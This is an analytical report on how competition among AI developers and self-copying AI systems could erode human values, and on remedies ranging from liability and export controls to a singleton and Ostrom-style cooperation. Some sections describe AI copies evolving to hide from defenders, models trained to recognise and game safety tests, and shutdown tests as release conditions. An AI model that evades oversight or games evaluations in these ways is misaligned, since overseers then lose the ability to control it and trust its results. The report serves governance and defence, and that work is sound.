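Recent history may make both seem less likely than they are. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. These countries can afford to do so because they are far above subsistence. Technology also changes conditions too quickly for any one set of institutions to drive out the others. If growth and invention slow down, people will have less to spare, and competition will have more time to eliminate the less competitive institutions.

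### Three ways to avoid it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. The first two restrain competitors. A strong defensive advantage makes restraint unnecessary, because a group can live inefficiently without losing its territory.

His example is the people of the Andaman Islands. For thousands of years, farmers couldn't cross the ocean to reach the most isolated islanders, so those islanders could keep hunting and gathering. Distance could protect future civilisations in a similar way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. Assadi applies Shulman's argument to this period, because patient agents can stop competing and live as they like only once they are safe from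 attack.

However, a group must survive until the protection arrives, and its members must be willing to give up consumption for a benefit they may never see. The Andaman islanders were lucky that their isolation came first.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they all fail. Assadi writes this as

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

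He doesn't give figures. If the three probabilities were 70%, 70% and 50%, for example, the lower bound would be about 25%. These probabilities are conditional on humanity neither going extinct nor losing power to an uncontrolled AI first. If there is a 20% chance that one of these happens first, the bound falls to about 20%.

Assadi concludes that only someone who is very confident that at least one condition will hold can dismiss the possibility. This is correct, but that confidence can come from three fairly ordinary beliefs. Someone who thinks each condition has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail gets a lower bound of only 0.8% on the possibility's probability. But the chances may not stay that high after each failure. Whatever kept a world from forming a government, such as deep distrust, may also make other kinds of coordination difficult. If that lowers the second condition's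 chance to 40%, the bound rises to 2.4%.

The probability that competition determines the future could also be higher than the bound, because a world government could exist and still do nothing about competition, or it could collapse. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. But the bound doesn't apply if competition might not determine the future even when all three conditions are absent, for instance because chance events matter more than efficiency.

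Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that an evolutionary future would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. His definition also covers futures that still have some value but fall far short of the best that was possible. This report uses the term for the process itself, the gradual loss through competition of traits or activities that people value for their own sake.

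Value erosion may also be hard to prevent. Assadi measures its tractability by how much the best realistic effort would lower its probability. Those who expect competition to overpower people's choices have reason to expect it to overpower choices to limit competition too. A world government might do more than other measures, but it brings its own dangers, including global tyranny.

### Must the outcome be bad?

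Assadi deliberately leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Fitness neither guarantees moral worth nor rules it out. Competition largely produced the present world, which contains many good things.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values came from the harsh competition that produced all complex life, so competition might produce love and curiosity again. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and future agents may also need to look after what they create.

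Bostrom answers that the conditions which rewarded these traits may not last. For example, an upload that can copy itself in a second has no children to raise. The fact that we like what evolution gave us is also weak evidence that we would like what it produces next. Any beings that competition produced would probably approve of much of what it gave them, because their standards would come from the same process. A joyless worker might look back on music and friendship as a primitive waste of time.

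Hanson takes a more favourable view of competitive futures than Bostrom does. His paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests that its model could guide early settlers who simply want their descendants to be the ones selection favours. For such settlers, the frontier would be a success. Assadi reports that Hanson also thinks legal systems, software and firms tend to "rot" as they age, and that a world government without rivals might do the same. A society that ended competition in order to protect its values could then lose them through decay.

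Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. If agents who enjoy life own all of an economy of size 1, and competition leaves them with 1% of an economy of size 1,000, they have ten times as much as before. Bostrom accepts that agents without feelings could benefit others in this way. He suggests maximizing the total that eudaemonic agents have, or at least keeping it above zero, rather than maximizing their share. But if the agents in the example could have had half of the larger economy, competition has deprived them of 98% of what was possible. This future may be a catastrophe by Dafoe's standard, even though it is a great improvement on the past.

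It also matters what the successful agents experience. Assadi suggests that digital minds might become better workers by taking more joy in their work, or by becoming more afraid of doing it badly. If both make a mind equally productive, selection won't favor a population of happy workers over a population of terrified ones.

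## Ways to change what competition rewards

If happy and terrified digital workers are equally productive, even a light tax on using terrified ones will give the happy ones an advantage. Bostrom calls this modifying the fitness function. The only alternative he sees is to stop harmful variants from arising. He thinks that can never be enough on its own, because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could if their minds were uploaded to computers, and he knows of no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

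A remedy can reduce how much a competitor gains from a harmful trait or how much the trait harms others. It can also restrict the copying that spreads the trait, or make the competitors less independent of each other.

### Reducing the private gain

Bostrom prefers taxing uploads that outsource parts of their minds, and subsidising those that keep their faculties, to banning outsourcing. He considers a ban crude because outsourcing would be the best way to do many tasks. Suppose it raises an upload's output by 30% in accounting and by 2% in conversation. A tax worth 5% of output would then stop uploads from outsourcing conversation but not accounting.

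A tax on haste among AI developers would require somebody to measure haste. Rönn's main proposal, the "reputational market", starts from this problem of measurement. He borrows the idea from Hanson's futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. Rönn describes three steps:

1. Participants say what they value for its own sake and propose ways to measure it.
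2. Forecasters bet on how each company will affect those measures.
3. The market combines the forecasts into a score, weighted by how much participants care about each measure.

In his example, forecasters expect an oil company to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and cause the loss of 1,053 years of healthy life. With weights of 0.05 per million tonnes and 0.1 per thousand years, the company scores 0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203, where a higher score means more harm. Participants can also vote for facts they want the company to publish. The company's reputation improves for a while if it publishes them and suffers if it withholds them.

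Companies would care about their reputations because a disreputable company would also damage the reputations of those that deal with it. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, might refuse to supply a reckless AI developer for fear of losing access to the machines it needs from the Dutch company ASML. ASML in turn needs investors, and Rönn hopes that pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in OECD countries alone, will start this chain of pressure. He points to carbon accounting, where companies already count their suppliers' emissions. Clients of his company, Normative, have invited an average of 19 suppliers each to its platform, though this doesn't show that emissions fell.

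Rönn knows that ratings can go wrong. ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance records. Ratings from different providers have an average correlation of only 54%, compared with 94% to 96% for credit ratings. One provider gives greenhouse gases 24 times as much weight as another. A market wouldn't settle such disagreements. If participants gave carbon 24 times the weight it has in his example, the oil company's score would rise from 0.12 to 0.47 even if the forecasts stayed the same.

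Catastrophes are a harder problem for the market. Forecasters learn every year how much an oil company emitted, but they can't learn from experience whether an AI developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%. Even at 1%, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. The market also couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting a catastrophe that killed everyone.

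Control of the chip supply can work without a market. Rönn uses the term "governance nodes" for suppliers that others can't do without, and in an interview with Andrew Keen he compared control of AI chips to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. In the most ambitious version, chips could not be used to train a model until its developer had shown that it was safe. Rönn conceded to Spencer Greenberg, in *Darwinian Demons* (2025), that this isn't realistic yet, because it is nearly impossible to know exactly what a large neural network will do. His current company, Lucid Computing, works on tracking the location of export-controlled chips, so he has a commercial interest in this more modest form of control.

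He would begin with American export controls. For example, the United States could sell chips to data centres in the Gulf only if their owners allowed the chips' location to be tracked. But knowing where the chips are doesn't show how carefully their owner trains a model, so competition would still reward haste unless suppliers also stopped supplying careless developers.

Cutting developers off from chips weakens the supplier's position over time. Rönn told Greenberg that China, which has lost access to the most advanced American chips, is racing to build its own supply chain. He hopes that mutual dependence will still push both sides to negotiate, since China and its allies control most of the minerals that chipmakers need. If either side learns to do without the other, it will have less reason to negotiate.

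### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it. In the example of careful and hasty firms, haste died out when each hasty firm bore all the damage it caused. Courts that awarded full damages would have the same effect, and the government wouldn't need to know in advance which precautions work best.

A company can't pay for the largest harms it might cause, so liability doesn't fully deter them. Suppose skipping a test gains a developer $2 billion but adds a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But if the developer is worth only $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is $1 billion and skipping the test is still profitable.

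The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, and governments to require developers to carry insurance. If skipping the test also created a 10% chance of such an accident, punitive damages of $20 billion would add $2 billion to the expected liability and make the shortcut unprofitable. The attack on Hugging Face might be such an accident. The proposal works only if smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe, and courts can take years to decide what caused an accident.

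Shared safety rules can take effect before an accident happens. If every developer must run the same test, none gains customers by skipping it. Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using a new model to build the next one would work the same way. Rules can fail when they don't cover every competitor or when they require a precaution that no longer helps. Large companies may also shape the rules to burden smaller ones, as Sacks suspects.

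Better defences reduce the harm even if no competitor changes its behaviour. Rönn wants more investment in ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and in wastewater monitoring for new diseases. He also co-wrote a report predicting a $270 billion market for defensive AI technology. But developers still gain by rushing, and they may take more risks if they rely on these defences.

### Restricting what gets copied

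The remedies so far would mostly change the behaviour of companies. Müller and colleagues want to control the AI systems themselves, by limiting when they can replicate and by treating model variants as genetic material. The comparison with genes is fairly close, because developers can adapt a model with a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and then attach the same adapter to copies elsewhere. They can also merge the parameters of two models into one that inherits from both. Müller and colleagues would also change selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. Harris's objective tests might help with this, as long as programs didn't learn to exploit them.

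Rana and Singh think regulators can't enforce the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without a way to tell when a system is becoming evolvable. They would add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks. They would also have developers of powerful agents keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges that went into each version. If an adapter later proved harmful, investigators could use these records to find every system that had inherited it.

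They would allow a release only under certain conditions:

- The system can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that its developer can revoke.
- The system runs in an isolated environment, and someone independent logs its riskier actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, fixed in advance, under conditions unlike those of its training.

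Rana and Singh call these explicit thresholds, but most are prohibitions and none includes a number. Epidemiology could supply one with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1. Regulators could estimate the same number for unsupervised copies of an AI system. If each copy makes five more and defenders delete 90% of those before they copy themselves, the number is 0.5 and the lineage shrinks by half each generation.

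Lineage records would cover only developers who keep them. Someone who downloads an open model and changes it at home can ignore the rules, and the changes that most need tracing may go unrecorded.

### Do restrictions breed resistance?

All such restrictions share a problem with antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it.

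Suppose a million unsupervised copies exist, and one of them is better at hiding, so that defenders delete only 70% of its offspring. Its reproduction number is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the others. After 20 generations, about one ordinary copy is left, along with more than 3,000 resistant ones, so the restriction has made a rare trait nearly universal in the population.

But without restriction, both kinds would have multiplied fivefold in each generation until they ran out of computers. Resistant copies would have remained a small share of the total but become far more numerous. Imperfect control can therefore be worth having even if it breeds resistance, because it gives defenders time to find something better. Antibiotics have saved many lives in the same way.

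Defenders can also make resistance less likely to arise. Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once because a virus that resists one of them rarely resists all. If one variant in a thousand can evade any given control, only one in a billion can evade three, provided that evading one doesn't help with the others. This condition may not hold for AI, because a system good at finding security flaws might use the same skill to get past three software controls. It would be safer to combine different kinds of controls, such as locked hardware and checks on who is paying for the computing.

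Bostrom describes a more radical approach, which is to remove the variation that selection needs. Engineers could encrypt the control system of a self-copying machine so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it. For changes that come from learning or redesign, he suggests a safety pact, in which an uploaded mind copies itself before a change and authorises the copy to reverse the change if it disapproves.

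Companies can evolve resistance too. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers could likewise train models to do well on a known test, so inspectors need some tests that neither the developers nor the models can recognise.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

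Biological competitors have sometimes lost some of their independence by joining a larger unit. Rönn gives the example of genes that harm the organism by jumping around the genome to copy themselves, and other genes that evolved to suppress them. AI developers could choose to join together. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead, although OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified. Rönn hopes that the United States and China will eventually form an AGI consortium, but he told Greenberg that they may first have to come as close to war as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cuban missile crisis.

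A larger unit still has competitors. Bostrom's argument for a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, starts from this fact. A country can tax whatever erodes its values, but selection between countries will work against that country unless the tax also makes it more productive. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies, but one grows by 2% a year and its rival by 3%, because the first protects what its people care about. The first country's share of their combined output falls below 1% within 500 years. Among uploads, the same decline could be very quick. A country that foresaw the decline might abandon its policy long before it fell far behind.

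A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can give up growth without being outcompeted. Bostrom counts a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, and even a widely shared moral code if it includes ways to enforce and preserve itself. A singleton could interfere very little in people's lives, and it could permit experiments as long as it kept the power to stop those that threatened its constitution.

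It would also have to hold together as people settled space. Bostrom suggests that every group of settlers should carry a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on, with checks that become stricter as technology improves. The checks must become stricter because a constant risk of defection would add up over the generations, as it does for patient settlers. If the risk were 1% in the first generation and halved in each later one, more than 98% of lineages would stay loyal forever.

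Bostrom himself warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. If a singleton had a 1% chance per century of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, it would probably have become one within 7,000 years. Honest mistakes could also become permanent, because a singleton would have no neighbours to compare itself with. A country with a disastrous policy can see that its neighbours are doing better.

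Rönn illustrates the danger with the "High-Tech Panopticon", a scenario that Bostrom published to provoke debate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watch anyone whose behaviour looks suspicious. Rönn fears that a world government created only to prevent catastrophes would end up like this, so he puts more hope in reputation. But his reputational market would work only if nearly every important company shunned the same offenders. If it worked everywhere and couldn't break down, it would be close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton. A mistaken score could then shut a company out of the whole economy.

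### Cooperation without a singleton

Some groups have escaped traps without a higher authority imposing a solution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade farmers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them.

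Fishers at Alanya in Turkey had fought over the best spots. They agreed to draw lots for their starting places each September and to move to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher who found someone else in his place would object at once.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, the users helped make the rules, and those who watched for cheating were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. She also studied fisheries elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where larger and more divided groups of fishers failed to agree on effective rules.

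There are few leading AI developers, which should help them agree. But they do much of their work in secret, and a small first penalty makes sense only if the first offence can't do irreversible harm. Ostrom's cases show that people can avoid a trap for a long time with much less than a singleton. They don't contradict Bostrom's claim about permanent control, since even the oldest had lasted only for centuries.

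The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed the incentives for states. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and have now eliminated about 99% of them. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers. A fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

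In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists detected this violation from air samples taken far away, but nobody can detect a reckless training run that way. Manufacturers also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a developer that gives up the AI race has no other way to get what the winner expects to gain.

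Most international agreements have weaker incentives. Rönn told Greenberg that countries set their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement and that no mechanism enforces them. He still thinks the agreement helps, because it encourages investors to put money into green technology.

### What exists in late 2026

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. A company might lose some customers after a bad audit, but otherwise the accord doesn't change the reward for moving fast.

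The United States and China have agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure commits them to slowing AI development. The talks could help if each government would hold back once it trusted the other to do so, but they don't reduce what either would gain by racing.

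California and New York have laws for the largest AI developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the fines alone hardly change the reward for rushing. But a published plan makes it easier for customers, employees and courts to notice when a developer doesn't follow it.

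The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue. Anthropic's maximum fine is about $138 million in 2026, less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it will exceed $1 billion in 2027. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would take away some of the revenue the developer had rushed to earn. In July 2026, the Union postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those rules apply, companies that rush AI into high-risk uses keep more of the gains.
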